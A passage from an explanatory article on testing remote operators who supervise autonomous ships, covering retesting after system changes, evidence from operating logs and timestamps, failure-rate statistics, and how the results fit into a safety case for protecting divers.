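| A new chart colour | The display review, and trials only if the colour could hide a mode label |
| A shorter fallback hold | Fallback trials with experienced operators, after the company's usual briefing |
| A new mode | Trials of every change into and out of it, and of any mode that looks similar |
| A slower satellite service | The time budget, then timed trials if operators would have less time |
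| A fourth ship for each operator | The whole test |

Running 59 new trials for every weekly update is impractical. A company can limit weekly updates to changes that don't affect modes and group the changes that do into two or three releases a year. Earlier trial results can still support the parts of the system that haven't changed, but this relies on an engineering argument, and the company has to explain why a new mode could not affect how operators read the old ones.

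### Evidence from ordinary shifts

Operating logs record real surprises, which are hard to stage. If the link fails once in every 100 hours, three ships in continuous operation will have about 260 fallback holds a year. The control room can calculate response times from time stamps, as air traffic services do for pilots, provided the clocks are synchronized. ICAO's draft requires message time stamps to be accurate to within a second.

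The analyst also has to know what each timestamp records. When a vehicle running Autoware reports its mode at regular intervals, each timestamp gives the time of that report, not the time of the last mode change. The log therefore has to keep the first report of each new mode, or the analyst can't tell when the operator's 40 seconds began.

In many holds the operator has nothing to do, so 260 uneventful holds can't all be counted as successes. The company can learn more from these holds by asking operators to write the reason for each stop in the logbook before the system fills it in. It can also look closely at the few events that did need a command. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is about an 8% chance of three or more failures in 20 such events. That many failures would justify an investigation, but wouldn't be enough to conclude that operators have got worse.

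The Asia-Pacific guidance requires air traffic services to report every month on links that perform too poorly, even when they have found none. Control rooms could do the same for mode errors, so that regulators can distinguish a month without errors from a month in which nobody checked for them.

### The result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The operator test supports one step in the argument. For the divers, the steps might be these:

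| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship sets off towards divers no more than twice a year | Logbooks and calls from dive boats | A busier diving season |
| The operator has 40 seconds | Measured delays and stopping distances | A slower link or a heavier ship |
| Operators fail less than 5% of the time | The trials | A fourth ship, new mode logic or different training |
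| The dive boat stops the ship in nine of the ten remaining cases | Tests of the emergency signal | A fault that disables both the signal and the operator's link |

The calculation should use the 5% failure rate that the test supports, even if no operator failed, because zero failures in 59 trials doesn't show that the rate is zero. The last row matters because the failure rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If one radio carries both the operator's commands and the emergency signal, its failure disables both, and the expected number of accidents is higher than one in 100 years.

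Someone also needs to watch for anything that would undermine each claim. The team monitoring the link will be the first to know when the delay exceeds three seconds, but it may not know that the operators' deadline depends on that figure. The safety case should record this dependence and specify a response, such as having the ship move off at half speed until the link recovers.

### The charge of false precision

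The 95% confidence covers only chance in which operators and events the testers sampled. It doesn't cover a simulator that is easier than operating at sea, a hazard nobody thought of or a bad guess about the correlation. Once the figure is in a safety case, it can seem as reliable as a link delay that engineers measure thousands of times a day. A company can also train its operators for the eight events in the test without making them better at anything else.

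A company that doesn't state an acceptable error rate still assumes one. If it puts one person in charge of three ships and relies on that person to stop them, it has assumed that operators will succeed often enough, just as Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would cope with an MCAS fault. Other people can test that assumption if the company writes it down as a number, but they can't test the IMO code's "ample time" because it doesn't specify how long that is.

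When a figure is in doubt, it is better to check whether the error would change the decision. If operators at sea failed 15% of the time instead of 5%, the company with one ship would expect an accident every 33 years instead of every 100. The company with 50 ships would expect three every two years instead of one. The second company's risk was already unacceptable at 5%, so paying for more trials to refine the figure would be a waste. The first company still has to decide whether its risk is acceptable, but starting the ship at half speed would probably protect the divers more than another hundred trials.

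ICAO's 60-second limit for pilots is also rough but useful. Each log entry names the airline, so an air traffic service can see which airlines' pilots regularly take longer. The limit is a round number and doesn't describe how pilots' response times are distributed.
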